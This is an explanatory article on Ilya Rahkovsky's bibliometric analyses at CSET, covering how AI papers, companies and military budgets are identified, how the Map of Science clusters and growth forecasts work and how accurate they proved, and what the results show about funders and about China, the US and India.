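# Ilya Rahkovsky's data analyses of AI research and the measurement of AI safety research

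## Who Ilya Rahkovsky is and what the work measures

Ilya Rahkovsky is an economist who worked as a data scientist at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Rahkovsky helped build CSET's map of the world's scientific literature, which groups papers by the citations between them, and used it with colleagues to study who pays for artificial intelligence research and where that research is growing. CSET and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a public platform for data tools on emerging technology, have also studied how much research deals with AI safety, meaning keeping AI systems from causing harm that their makers did not intend. Rahkovsky contributed to some of this safety work but is not known to have contributed to the rest.

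These biographical details come from CSET's undated profile *Ilya Rahkovsky*, which the centre now lists under its alumni. Rahkovsky holds a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Michigan-Dearborn and a doctorate in economics from Michigan State University. Before CSET, Rahkovsky was a research economist at the US Department of Agriculture, working on consumer demand, spatial competition (how the location of sellers affects prices and choice) and the economics of information. Rahkovsky also taught statistics and machine learning at Johns Hopkins University. At CSET, Rahkovsky worked on the structure of science and technology, the Map of Science, technical talent and venture capital.

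Most of Rahkovsky's papers have nothing to do with AI. Rankless' *Ilya Rahkovsky*, a profile that draws on the open publication database OpenAlex, indexes 25 papers, of which 16 deal with obesity, physical activity and diet and 11 with consumer attitudes and food labelling (a paper can fall under both). The co-authors include Hunt Allcott, Rebecca Diamond and Jessie Handbury. The profile also gives a broader total of 48 papers with about 1,100 citations, compared with 560 citations for the 25 papers that meet the stricter rules of its index. Both totals are defensible, since they follow different rules about what to include. Nearly every figure that Rahkovsky later helped to produce at CSET also depends on such a rule.

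### What bibliometrics counts

Bibliometrics measures research through publications, the citations between them, the institutions where their authors work and the funders they acknowledge. It doesn't measure whether a paper is right or important, but a computer can process a hundred million records, far more than any panel of experts could read.

Suppose a researcher in Delhi and a researcher in Pittsburgh write a paper on speech recognition together. They cite an older paper from Osaka and, in a closing note, thank the US National Science Foundation for a grant. The database records one citation link between the two papers and one paper funded by the National Science Foundation. CSET counts the new paper in full for each country, so India and the United States each gain one paper. If the Pittsburgh researcher also holds a post in Toronto, Canada gains one too, and adding up the national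 totals would count the same paper three times.

The effect is large enough to matter. *Mapping India's AI Potential* (Chahal, Abdulla and colleagues, 2021), a survey of Indian talent, research, patents, investment and computing that Rahkovsky co-authored, counted 84,384 AI papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author in India. Of these, 5,339 also had an author in the United States. Because whole counting credits those papers in full to both countries, it is a poor way to divide the world's output into shares, though it is a reasonable way to count the papers a country took part in.

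Missing data cause more trouble than double counting. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021), a study of six large research funders, used 104.9 million articles from CSET's merged corpus, a deduplicated collection of scholarly records. Of these articles, 40.6 million listed no country and 86.9 million acknowledged no funder. Some of the research without a listed funder surely had no grant; in other cases the researchers did not mention their funding or the database did not record it. The team took the acknowledgments at face value and did not try to guess the missing ones. They concluded that the gaps rule out comparing funders directly, so they compared the research areas each funder supports against that funder's own median.

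A policy centre wants these numbers despite their gaps mostly because officials have to answer questions about whole industries and fields. *Identifying AI-Related Companies* (Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky, 2020) gives the example of a government that fears unfriendly nations are siphoning off private AI innovations. To learn how many deals between foreign investors and domestic AI companies its regulators allowed last year, someone must first decide which companies are AI companies. Research agencies face a similar problem when they ask whether their grants go to growing or stagnating areas of science. In both cases the count can only be as good as the definition it uses. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) tested this and found that a simple model of national competition in AI depends strongly on how the analyst identifies AI papers and which datasets they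 use.

### How CSET decides that a paper is about AI

CSET relies on researchers' own judgment to define AI research. Authors who post a paper on arXiv, a large online server for preprints, choose subject labels for it. James Dunham, Jennifer Melot and Dewey Murdick of CSET counted a paper as AI if its authors had chosen artificial intelligence, multiagent systems or either of the two machine learning labels, one under computer science and the other under statistics. Papers with none of these labels served as non-AI examples. Dunham and colleagues used the titles and abstracts of both groups to train SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict whether a paper counted as AI, and then ran it on papers that have no arXiv label.

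They trained separate classifiers for computer vision, natural language processing and robotics. Each one works independently, so a paper can occasionally be classified as robotics but not as AI. These cases are harmless in small numbers, but they show that "AI" here means roughly "resembles what arXiv authors file under AI", which is narrower than some people's usage and wider than others'.

The classifier works only on English text. In the funding study, it covered articles from 2010 to 2020 with an English title and abstract. Rahkovsky and colleagues assumed that earlier English-language articles were not about AI. For Chinese-language articles, about 11% of the total, they used a keyword query and counted an article as non-AI if it contained none of the listed Chinese terms. They counted a cluster of papers as AI when the classifier and the query together identified more than half of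 its articles as AI.

CSET's *Identifying AI Research*, a July 2023 evaluation by Christian Schoeberl, Autumn Toney and Dunham, compared the available methods and recommended the arXiv-trained classifier for English papers. The alternatives missed more papers from important AI conferences and made far more errors on arXiv's science and engineering preprints. Dunham had helped build the classifier, and a test on arXiv preprints favours a model trained on arXiv labels, though the conference results are less open to that objection. The larger problem is that the evaluators did not test the Chinese keyword query directly, and they treated their results for English keyword search as a reason for caution. Comparisons between China and other countries therefore rest on two different methods, and the accuracy of the Chinese query is largely unknown.

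### Companies, investments and military budgets

Several of the reports that Rahkovsky co-authored at CSET apply the same kind of counting to things other than papers, where the definition problem arises even sooner. The clearest example is *Identifying AI-Related Companies*, in which Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky took 164 companies that had each hired at least two recent PhD graduates from top US AI programmes and ranked them by four measures: those hires, AI publications, papers at top AI conferences and AI patent families (groups of patent filings on the same invention). IBM came first in patents, with 9,047 families, and thirtieth in conference papers. Yahoo came fourth in conference papers, but the search found no AI patents for it. Facebook was second in hiring and twenty-first in patents.

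Arnold and colleagues sensibly concluded that the right measure depends on the question. A trade official may care about patents, while a science official may care about conference papers. Their appendix notes that the count left out four conferences missing from the database, including NeurIPS and ICML, the two best-known meetings in machine learning. This omission deserves more weight than they give it, because the conference ranking could look rather different with those four included.

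For CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* (September 2020), Zachary Arnold, Rahkovsky and Tina Huang added up venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions. Privately held AI companies attracted nearly $40 billion in disclosed investment in 2019, across more than 3,100 transactions. US companies received $25.2 billion of it, or 64%. Many deals have no public price, and the market could be twice as large with estimates for these included. China's market roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell almost to its 2015 level. The figures exclude publicly traded companies, and so most of the spending by the largest technology firms. Arnold alone wrote the Brookings commentary *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, which draws recommendations from these findings, the first being not to panic about China.

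The investment figures depend on finding the right companies in commercial databases, and a later study suggests that this is harder than it looks. *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (Arnold, Boisson and colleagues, 2021) was a joint project of CSET and the software company Amplyfi, and Rahkovsky was one of its six authors. The team used language models to search 235,000 Chinese-language documents for organisations that seemed to be active in AI, and human annotators checked a subsample of 3,156 names. Most were duplicates, products or other things that weren't companies. Of the 888 that were real companies, 97% appeared in at least one of two leading databases, but only 21% had an AI label or description there.

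That does not mean that the databases miss four-fifths of China's AI industry, because the model counted any involvement in AI, including an electric-car maker with a smart dashboard as well as specialist start-ups. To estimate how many of the 704 unlabelled companies the model had wrongly flagged, the team looked closely at 40 and found that 28 had some meaningful AI activity. If that share holds for the rest, the databases fail to label nearly 500 AI-active companies in this subsample alone. The estimate is rough because the check was small, but it points to a weakness in any method that searches company descriptions for AI keywords, as Arnold and his co-authors had done in their earlier work on investment.

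*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) also uses keywords, in this case to study US defence research. It searches the 2020 research budget books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA. These books divide spending into large programme elements, smaller projects within them, and components within those. Of 2,312 components, 789 matched a keyword for autonomy and 287 a keyword for AI, and more than two-thirds of the AI components also matched autonomy. The spending estimates depend heavily on the counting method. For DARPA's AI research in the fiscal years 2018 to 2020, the total is about $1.6 billion if only the matching components are counted, $3.1 billion if whole programme elements are counted, and $4.2 billion under the most inclusive method.

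For example, one Air Force programme had a budget of $1.15 billion for 2018 to 2024 and a single project. The project matched an AI keyword because its description named AI among many research topics, but none of its six components matched. The whole $1.15 billion therefore counts as AI research at the highest tier and none of it at the lowest. Konaev and colleagues, including Rahkovsky, published all three estimates and advised readers to treat them more as signs of priorities than as sums of money, which seems right.

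The remaining two reports with Rahkovsky as a confirmed author came out in the same month in spring 2021. One, written with Diana Gehlhaus for CSET, describes the US labour market for AI workers, and the other is the funding study. CSET's profile of Rahkovsky also lists *Small Data's Big AI Potential* (September 2021), on AI methods that do not need massive labelled datasets, and the Country Activity Tracker (August 2022), an online tool with national figures on AI research, patents and investment, but it does not specify Rahkovsky's part in either. The tracker has remained in use since Rahkovsky left the centre. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) uses its figures for a series that runs up to 2025.

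### Three levels of involvement

Rahkovsky is an author of some of CSET's studies of AI research and has no known role in others. Rahkovsky's role is best documented for the funding study, because the journal printed a statement of who did what. Rahkovsky "implemented the methods" and co-wrote the text. Autumn Toney analysed the results and made the figures. Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans of SciTech Strategies, a firm CSET paid for its help, led the development and testing of the methods. Murdick oversaw the project. So Rahkovsky took clustering and forecasting techniques that others had invented and made them run on CSET's much larger and messier collection of papers.

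Rahkovsky provided data support for CSET's 2022 brief on AI safety research. The better-known counts of AI safety papers, published in 2024 and later, are ETO's work, and Rahkovsky has no known role in them. Citing them as Rahkovsky's findings would be a mistake, even where they draw on data or methods from the earlier period.

Rahkovsky's published record on AI consists of measurements and does not appear to include a personal statement about how dangerous AI is. The nearest thing is the strategic half of the military study, where Rahkovsky, Konaev and three colleagues made joint recommendations. They found that most US military research programmes on autonomy and AI did not mention safety or security attributes, and urged the Department of Defense to emphasise both at every stage of a system's life. They also wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China and Russia on AI safety.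 They thought the short-term danger lay less in machines replacing humans than in systems failing to work as promised and inexperienced soldiers misusing them. Nothing in the report indicates which of the five argued for what.

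## How the research clusters are built and their growth forecast

To assess whether funders support growing areas of AI, the 2021 funding study divided science into research clusters, the citation-based groups of papers that make up CSET's map. Whole disciplines are too broad for this purpose, and a list of topics drawn up in advance will miss new ones. The idea of research clusters comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who thought that researchers form communities of perhaps a hundred members around shared problems, and that citations are one way to find them. It makes more sense to group papers than people because one researcher can work on several problems at once.

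### Merging four databases

Rahkovsky and colleagues combined three large citation databases, Web of Science, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph, with the Chinese National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a collection of Chinese-language literature. Together the four held 382.8 million records. Many papers appear in more than one database, and the databases don't share a numbering system, so the team had to find the duplicates itself.

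The matching process compared six features of each record: the title, the abstract, the year, the authors' surnames, the references and the DOI (a permanent code publishers give to a paper). It first removed accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from the text so that trivial differences would not prevent a match. Two records that agreed on at least three features counted as one paper. For example, two records with the same title, year and surnames were joined even if only one included the DOI. A further pass used fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in wording, on the titles and abstracts of papers from the same year. This left 237.6 million documents.

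The citation map includes only the 108.9 million articles that cited, or were cited by, at least one other paper in the data. This rule excluded more than half of the documents, and the share excluded varied by language. Of 12.1 million documents with a Japanese title, only about 500,000 had a known citation link. The team thought that most of the others were probably not scientific articles. Some evidence supports this, since 3.7 million of the 4.5 million documents whose authors listed a Japanese institution were kept.

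But a missing citation link can also mean that the software failed to recognise a reference. The CNKI data had no ready-made citation links, so the team matched the text of each reference to the titles in all four databases. This matched about half of the non-Chinese references in CNKI, compared with about three-quarters of references in Web of Science. Some Chinese-language papers therefore look less connected to the rest of science than they are, and the data cannot show how many.

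### From citations to clusters

The team began with the 54.7 million papers that had both a citation and a reference, in a network of about 1.4 billion links. They ran the Leiden algorithm, which moves papers between groups to look for a division with high modularity. In its usual form, modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected there by chance. If 60% of links fall inside groups and 20% would by chance, the modularity is 0.4.

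A setting called the resolution controls the size of the clusters. The team tried 20 values and picked one that gave clusters of several hundred papers on average. This produced about 224,000 preliminary clusters, ranging from two papers to more than 20,000. Clusters with fewer than 50 papers changed too much from run to run, so the team dissolved them, which left 126,915. It then assigned each leftover paper, including those with only a citation or only a reference, to the cluster it had the most links with, and repeated this step for papers still unassigned. The team left out about four million papers whose links were too weak to place them. The finished map held 104.9 million papers, or about 830 per cluster.

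The team checked the quality of the clusters in two ways. First, it measured modularity on historical slices of the data and found a mean of 0.183. With so many clusters, almost no citations would fall inside one by chance, so on the usual definition of modularity a little under a fifth of all citations stay within a cluster. Second, it used review articles, which survey the literature on a topic and so show what an expert thinks belongs together. It counted any paper with 100 to 1,000 references as a review and found that, on average, 24.3% of the references were in the same cluster as the review. Both figures are far above chance, but most of what a paper cites still lies outside its own cluster.

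The two figures hardly changed when the team reran the algorithm from ten random starting points (the standard deviations were 0.0018 and 0.0025), and the paper describes this as great stability. But this applies only to the overall score. Two runs can score equally well and still group a given paper with different ones, which matters a good deal for a small field like AI.

Porous clusters also make it harder to study a single topic. Rahkovsky and colleagues give the example of control systems for self-driving ground vehicles, which a person would treat as one area but the algorithm may split across several clusters. If one of those clusters is growing fast while the others stagnate, an analyst who looks only at the fast one will misjudge the field.

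To draw the map, the team measured how strongly each cluster connects to the others. The strength of cluster A's connection to cluster B is the number of links between them divided by all of A's links to other clusters, so it can differ by direction. If a small cluster has 100 outside links and 40 of them go to a large cluster with 4,000 outside links, the connection strength is 0.4 from the small cluster to the large one, but 0.01 in the other direction. A layout program then uses each cluster's 20 strongest connections to place related clusters close together. Distances on the flat map are approximate because an exact picture would need thousands of dimensions, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the map.

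### The growth score

Three of Rahkovsky's co-authors, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, had already worked out the forecasting method in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020). They tried to predict which clusters would increase their share of world research output by at least 8% a year over three years, which Rahkovsky and colleagues call extreme growth. Growth of 8% a year for three years makes the share about 26% larger (1.08³ ≈ 1.26). World output grows by roughly 2% a year, so a cluster that now publishes 100 papers a year would need to publish about 134 a year three years later.

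The 8% threshold comes from business, where portfolio analysts have long used 10% revenue growth to identify promising markets; 8% growth in share is about 10% growth in papers. The threshold is a convention, so a cluster that grows 7.9% a year isn't meaningfully different from one that grows 8.1%. Klavans and colleagues also measure growth from the cluster's peak year, so that a recovery alone doesn't qualify. A cluster whose share peaked two years before the forecast needs to grow 8% a year over five years, which would put it about 47% above that peak.

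Rahkovsky and colleagues scored only the 55,975 clusters with at least 20 papers in the previous 12 months, since smaller ones are too erratic. In a cluster with five papers a year, two extra papers are enough for extreme growth. The score has four inputs:

- Paper vitality measures how young the cluster's papers are. It is the average of 1/(age + 1), with age in years. Three papers aged 0, 1 and 4 years give 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so their vitality is 0.57.
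- Growth stage is 1/(1 + years since the cluster's share of world output peaked). A cluster at its peak this year gets 1, and one that peaked four years ago gets 0.2.
- Top-250 sources is the logarithm of the number of papers in the 250 journals and conferences with the highest citation scores.
- Citation vitality measures how recent the citations to the cluster's papers are. It averages 1/(age + 1) over the citing papers, first for each cited paper and then across the cluster, and takes the fourth root.

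The team standardised each input by subtracting the mean of all clusters and dividing by the standard deviation, so that 2 means two standard deviations above the average cluster. The score is then

0.473 × paper vitality + 0.292 × growth stage + 0.113 × top-250 sources + 0.1 × citation vitality.

The weights come from the 2020 study, which fitted them to forecasts from 2013 and 2014 in Scopus, Elsevier's citation database. Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators and kept four. A cluster's size added almost nothing to the forecasts, but its stage mattered a lot. Of the clusters with at least 20 papers, about a fifth of those at their peak in the forecast year went on to grow exceptionally, compared with fewer than one in 200 of those that had peaked four years earlier.

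They give a real case that shows the arithmetic, a cluster on software-defined networks (computer networks under the control of a central program) as it stood in 2014:

| Input | Standardised value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper vitality | 5.03 | 0.473 | 2.379 |
| Growth stage | 3.47 | 0.292 | 1.013 |
| Papers in top 250 journals | 3.12 | 0.113 | 0.353 |
| Change in reference vitality | 0.54 | 0.100 | 0.054 |
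| Score | | | 3.799 |

This was the highest score in computing that year, and the cluster's share then grew by 45.9% a year, which roughly tripled it.

The last input in the table differs from the one in the 2021 formula. Klavans and colleagues fitted the weight of 0.1 to a measure of whether a cluster's newest papers cite more recent work than its papers did over the previous ten years. Rahkovsky and colleagues applied the same weight to the recency of the citations that the cluster receives. This substitution is a weakness in the method, but it probably did little harm because the weight is the smallest of the four.

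The 2021 paper calls the result a probability, but it includes a value of 3.8, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Klavans and colleagues say that the score ranks clusters and does not predict how fast they will grow. Their ten top-scoring clusters in computing show this. The tenth, on the internet of things, grew fastest, at 54.8% a year, while one with a slightly higher score, on the energy efficiency of mobile networks, shrank by 1% a year. Eight of the ten exceeded the 8% growth threshold. For CSET's map, Rahkovsky and colleagues ranked the 55,975 active clusters and flagged the top 2,000, or 3.6%.

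### How accurate the forecasts were in backtests

Extreme growth is rare, so a forecaster who never predicted it would be right nearly all the time but useless. The critical success index (CSI), a measure from weather forecasting, avoids this problem by ignoring correct predictions that nothing would happen. It divides the number of correct positive forecasts by the sum of correct positives, false alarms and misses. Suppose a forecaster issues three storm warnings, and one storm arrives as predicted and another without warning. The CSI is 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or 0.25. Klavans and colleagues describe a score of 0.25 as roughly the state of the art for storms three days ahead, and they adopted it as their target for research three years ahead. The target comes from FUSE, a US intelligence research programme on spotting new technologies early, and one of the three authors had been its founding manager.

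CSET's version fell short of it, with an average CSI of 0.17. Rahkovsky and colleagues built nine maps from different random starts for each of three earlier periods (2014 to 2017, 2015 to 2018 and 2016 to 2019) and compared the forecasts with what happened. Every map's CSI was close to the average.

If the number of flagged clusters equals the number that really grow, false alarms and misses are equal, and a CSI of 0.17 means that about 29% of the flags are right. Of 2,000 flags, about 580 would be correct and 1,420 wrong, and the forecast would miss another 1,420 clusters that did grow. Random flagging would get only 3.6% right, or about 70, so the forecast would be about eight times better than chance. That is accurate enough for drawing up a list of clusters to look into, but not for deciding a grant.

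However, the 3.6% is the share of clusters that the team chose to flag, and the true rate of extreme growth may be different. Klavans and colleagues found a rate of about 1.5% among Scopus clusters with at least 20 papers. A CSET analysis of the map counted 50,076 clusters that had grown by an average of 8% or more a year over the past three years, and 4,187 with a forecast of extreme growth. The historical count uses a plain three-year average and probably includes many small clusters, so the two numbers are hardly comparable. But the gap shows that the claim that the forecast does better than chance depends heavily on how growth is defined.

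Klavans and colleagues did better, with a CSI of 0.2 to 0.33 according to the later paper. Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute the difference to their own data, because links between four mismatched databases are sparser than links within Scopus, which makes the clusters less distinct. That is plausible, but some of the 2020 results also benefited from later data. Many of those tests used maps built with citations from after the forecast date, which Klavans and colleagues call a leak of future information. The method also works better in some fields than in others. In one of their two maps, about 43% of the flags in computing were right, compared with 20% in a group of fields that includes law, economics and political science.

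CSET's forecast scores for AI clusters averaged 0.19, but individual maps ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. The team traced most of this spread to the algorithm's random element, which changes the membership of the AI clusters between runs. The forecast for AI could therefore look poor or excellent depending on a random starting number. A claim about any single AI cluster deserves much less trust than the average suggests.

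### The map today

CSET released the Map of Science as a prototype in October 2021, and ETO launched its own version a year later. Murdick conceived the project, and Rahkovsky designed and built an early cluster dataset and an interface that informed the first version. The map had over 85,000 clusters by December 2023 (CSET, 2023). It now has about 91,000, and much of the method has changed.

The current clusters use different sources from the earlier ones. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* lists The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv, with over 280 million publications between them. CNKI is no longer included, so the map misses papers that appear only in journals based in China. This matters because people use the map to compare China with other countries, and ETO advises caution in such comparisons.

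In December 2025 the team also stopped relying on citations alone. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, a citation-only cluster could contain papers on very different subjects just because one cited another. Katherine Quinn of CSET developed a hybrid method that also compares titles and abstracts. A multilingual language model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and the Leiden algorithm then groups papers using both text similarity and citations. This should help with papers whose references the software fails to match, since they can still be clustered by their text.

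The current method also deals with the randomness more directly. The team sets aside recent or poorly connected papers, runs the algorithm five times, and ignores any citation link between two papers that land in the same cluster in fewer than three runs. It then clusters the papers again, dissolves groups of fewer than 50 as before, and adds the set-aside papers to the clusters they fit best. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the research cluster dataset reports that fewer than 1% of papers now switch clusters between runs. This is much more convincing evidence of stability than the steady modularity of 2021, because it measures whether individual papers stay in the same cluster.

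The map is still slow to show new fields. ETO adds papers about once a month (the live map was last updated on October 15, 2026), but a new paper joins an existing cluster, usually the one it cites most. New clusters appear only when the team rebuilds the whole map. Rahkovsky and colleagues warned that a line of research can take off within one to three years, but they expected a rebuild only every three to five. Until the map is rebuilt, papers from a new field are spread among older clusters, and a forecast of cluster growth will tend to miss the kind of surprise that policymakers want to hear about.

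### The forecast in use

Rahkovsky and colleagues made their forecast with data from late October 2020. They assumed that papers take about 150 days to reach the databases, so the forecast covered May 2020 to May 2023 and could be checked from late October 2023. Nobody appears to have published an assessment of its accuracy. The clusters in the current map do not correspond one to one with earlier ones, so checking the forecast now would require going back to the 2020 clusters and assigning three years of later papers to them.

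*Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, an undated Emerging Technology Observatory post about a new forecasting model, reports that the 2021 formula had a precision of only about 10% over time, meaning that about one in ten flagged clusters went on to extreme growth. The post does not specifically mention the May 2020 forecast, but it is the closest thing to an evaluation of it. The 10% figure is well below the 29% that the backtests suggested.

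How bad a 10% hit rate is depends on how common extreme growth was among the clusters that the old formula scored. If the rate was similar to that in the new model's data, just under 9%, the flags were hardly better than random picks. If it was closer to the 1.5% in Scopus, a 10% hit rate would still be useful. The pandemic, which disrupted publishing worldwide, and the changes to the databases and clusters since 2021 may each explain part of the shortfall.

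In an early attempt to improve the forecast, Boyack and Klavans (2022), working under contract for CSET, published data on 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters to find out which combination worked best. ETO eventually replaced the four-part formula with a neural network that has 141 inputs, including publication trends, the share of preprints and reviews, and collaboration between countries. The network is harder to explain than a weighted sum, but ETO accepted this because of what it calls huge gains in predictive power.

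Those gains also call for caution because the test clusters come from the same years as the training clusters. The team trained the network on forecasts from 2015 to 2022 and held back a fifth of the clusters for testing. The test therefore shows that the network can forecast growth for unfamiliar clusters within the training years, which is easier than forecasting growth in a future year. Its current forecasts cover 2026 to 2028, so they can't be properly scored until at least 2029.

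## What the studies found about funders, countries and the AI workforce

Rahkovsky and colleagues used their growth forecast to see how often six large public funders supported growing areas of AI. In October 2020, their map had 600 AI clusters with at least 20 papers in the previous 12 months, which together held just over a million papers. The team flagged 161 of the clusters (26.8%) for extreme growth by May 2023.

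### Funders and the growing areas of AI

Most papers on the map acknowledge no funder, so the raw shares can mislead. In a typical AI cluster, 19.3% of papers acknowledge the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NNSFC) and 0.2% acknowledge the European Research Council (ERC). Much of this gap is real, since the NNSFC accounts for about three-quarters of all acknowledgments to the six funders, but some of it may come from missing acknowledgments.

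For each funder, the team calculated the share of papers that acknowledge it in each of the 600 clusters and took the median. A funder counts as supporting a cluster if its share there is above its own median, so each funder is compared only with itself. For example, the ERC counts as supporting a cluster where 1% of papers acknowledge it, because that is five times its median. The NNSFC's median is almost 20%, so a 10% share is too low to count as support.

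This rule counts every funder as supporting about 300 clusters, however much it spends, so it can show where a funder concentrates its support but not how large that support is. It also corrects for missing acknowledgments only if they are missing at a similar rate everywhere. If Japanese roboticists left out their funder more often than Japanese linguists did, the rule would understate Japan's focus on robotics.

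The table gives the results. The last column comes from dividing the study's own counts of funded papers.

| Funder | Median share of a cluster's papers | Supported clusters with an extreme growth forecast | Funded papers in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Research Council (ERC) | 0.2% | 36.2% | 42.6% |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | 1.7% | 35.0% | 40.6% |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China (NNSFC) | 19.3% | 30.7% | 39.9% |
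| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 0.4% | 30.0% | 43.7% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) | 1.0% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| European Commission (EC) | 1.3% | 21.9% | 25.1% |
| All 600 AI clusters | | 26.8% | 33.3% |

A funder that chose 300 of the 600 clusters at random would support about 80 flagged ones, and usually between 70 and 91. The ERC supported about 109, the NSF 105 and the European Commission 66, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for these three. The NNSFC is borderline at 92, and the NIH and the JSPS are within the range. Counting papers instead of clusters changes the order and puts the NIH first.

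These are differences in forecasts, though, and the forecasts were weak. In the backtests, the average critical success index for AI clusters was 0.19. If 161 AI clusters actually had extreme growth, the same number the team flagged, that score would mean about 32% of the flags were right, compared with 27% for random picks. The gap of 43 flagged clusters between the ERC and the European Commission would then correspond to an expected gap of about three clusters that actually grew. If only 60 AI clusters grew, the forecast would be more informative, but the expected gap would still be about seven. Both estimates assume that the funders had no ability to spot growth beyond what the forecast captures.

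The formula favours clusters with young papers and a recent peak, so the percentages are evidence of the kind of research the ERC and the NSF supported at the time, but poor evidence that either funder is good at picking research that will grow. Rahkovsky and colleagues called the observed rates only slightly above chance and left open whether the differences come from policies that favour risk. They also did not settle whether a funder starts the activity in a cluster or joins it later, which acknowledgments alone can hardly show. Some funders also have aims other than growth. Japan, for example, gives high priority to robots for elder care, which is a good reason to fund robotics whatever the forecast.

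The funders differed more clearly in the subjects they supported. About half of the flagged AI clusters were in computer vision. The NNSFC was above its median in four of the five leading vision clusters but only one of the five leading language clusters. The ERC and the JSPS were more active in the language clusters. Most of the funders supported most of the leading robotics clusters.

The study's text overstates China's share of the papers in the flagged clusters. It gives 48.6%, but the study's table lists 127,378 Chinese papers out of 344,022, which is 37%. The team may have left out papers from other countries and papers with no listed country, since dividing by the combined total for China, the European Union, Japan and the United States gives 48.1%. The study contrasts China's share with its 1% of the cluster on bias and fairness, and that contrast holds with either figure.

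### Small data and the rise of language models

Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky (2021) argued in *Small Data's Big AI Potential* that China's large population and extensive data collection give it less of an advantage than people often assume when they compare countries' strength in AI, because several AI methods need little labelled data collected in advance. They used CSET's research clusters to study five groups of these methods.

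| Method | How it copes with a shortage of labelled data | Clusters | Papers, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian methods | Start from explicit prior assumptions and update them | 78 | 32,247 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns by trial and error, often in a simulation | 43 | 27,137 |
| Data labelling | Labels data automatically or picks the examples most worth labelling | 16 | 11,405 |
| Transfer learning | Learns a task with plentiful data, then adapts to one with little | 9 | 8,102 |
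| Artificial data | Creates extra examples, for instance by rotating photos | 4 | 1,433 |

To find the 150 clusters, which contain 80,324 papers, the team looked for phrases such as "few-shot learning" that appeared in at least 10% of a cluster's papers. They then removed 91 irrelevant clusters by hand, including some on "active learning" as a classroom technique. They counted every paper in the remaining clusters, whatever its subject. This inflates the Bayesian total in particular, because on average only 41% of the papers in a Bayesian cluster were about AI. The team describes the whole analysis as exploratory.

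Transfer learning was the only one of the five with a higher growth forecast than AI as a whole. The forecasts are compared using a "future growth index", which is 100,000 divided by the average rank of a category's clusters in CSET's growth forecast. The transfer learning clusters had an average rank of 3,761 among some 55,000, which gives an index of 26.6. An index half as high wouldn't mean half as much growth, because the index is based only on ranks. With just nine clusters, a single one can also change the index a lot. If one had ranked 30,000th instead of 3,761st, the index would have dropped to about 15.

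The biggest change in AI research over the following years was the rise of large language models. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, a post about its dashboard of English-language research trends, counts more than 130,000 articles on them from 2019 to 2024. The field grew by 886% over that period, or about 58% a year. Language models weren't among the five groups of methods, and the earlier report's search phrases didn't include them.

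Still, the forecast for transfer learning was roughly right. Developers train a language model on huge amounts of general text, and it can then handle a particular task with few examples or none. This fits Chahal and colleagues' description of transfer learning and supports their claim that a lack of labelled data need not stop a project. But it fits poorly with their broader message about small data, because the first stage of training needs more text than ever. The funding study did somewhat better. Clusters on text completion and neural conversation models ranked second and third among its flagged language clusters, but they were only two of the 161 clusters on its list, and nothing in the ranking suggested growth on this scale.

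The small-data report also tentatively recommended that the US government consider spending more on transfer learning. The US government provided a smaller share of funding for small-data research than for AI research in general. However, only 20% to 30% of the papers had usable funding information, and American companies funded a larger share of this research than of AI overall. Fast growth and plentiful private money could equally be reasons for the government to spend elsewhere.

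### China, the United States and India

China published the most papers on transfer learning and data labelling, and the United States led in the other three categories. By age-corrected citations (roughly citations per year), the United States ranked first in all five categories, while China ranked second in four and seventh in Bayesian methods. The forecast showed China extending its lead in transfer learning, though only in the number of papers.

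The same split between volume and citations appears in AI research as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, of which 25% had Chinese authors and 18% had American authors. Both countries had larger shares of the top-cited articles, the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. The United States led with 36%, twice its share of all articles, followed by China with 31%. The Chinese Academy of Sciences led all institutions in both total and top-cited articles.

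These figures leave out articles published only in Chinese. The funding study included Chinese-language papers, and in its AI clusters China's share was 34% and the US share 18%. The US share is the same in both counts, but China's differs by nine points. Language is the obvious candidate to explain this gap, though it may not explain all of it, because the two counts also cover different years and define AI differently.

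More recent figures for individual topics show that the balance can change quickly. In research on autonomy, which covers self-driving technology and systems of cooperating machines, ETO attributes 19% of articles from 2019 to 2024 to China and 18% to the United States. Chinese output grew by 268% over the period and American output by 28%. Each country had about 26% of the top-cited articles, so by that measure the United States lacked the citation lead that the small-data report found in every category. In AI for medicine, the United States still produced more articles, with 21% to China's 15%.

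India has an even wider gap between volume and citations. It ranked fourth in AI papers published from 2010 to 2019, behind China, the United States and the United Kingdom, but only 15th in citations, according to the brief Rahkovsky co-authored. Chahal and colleagues link this gap to how little Indian researchers collaborate with foreign ones. Only 16% of Indian AI papers had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten largest producers, and about 40% of those papers had an American co-author. Surveys of Indian scientists point to bureaucracy, a lack of money for international work, and bias against researchers from poorer countries.

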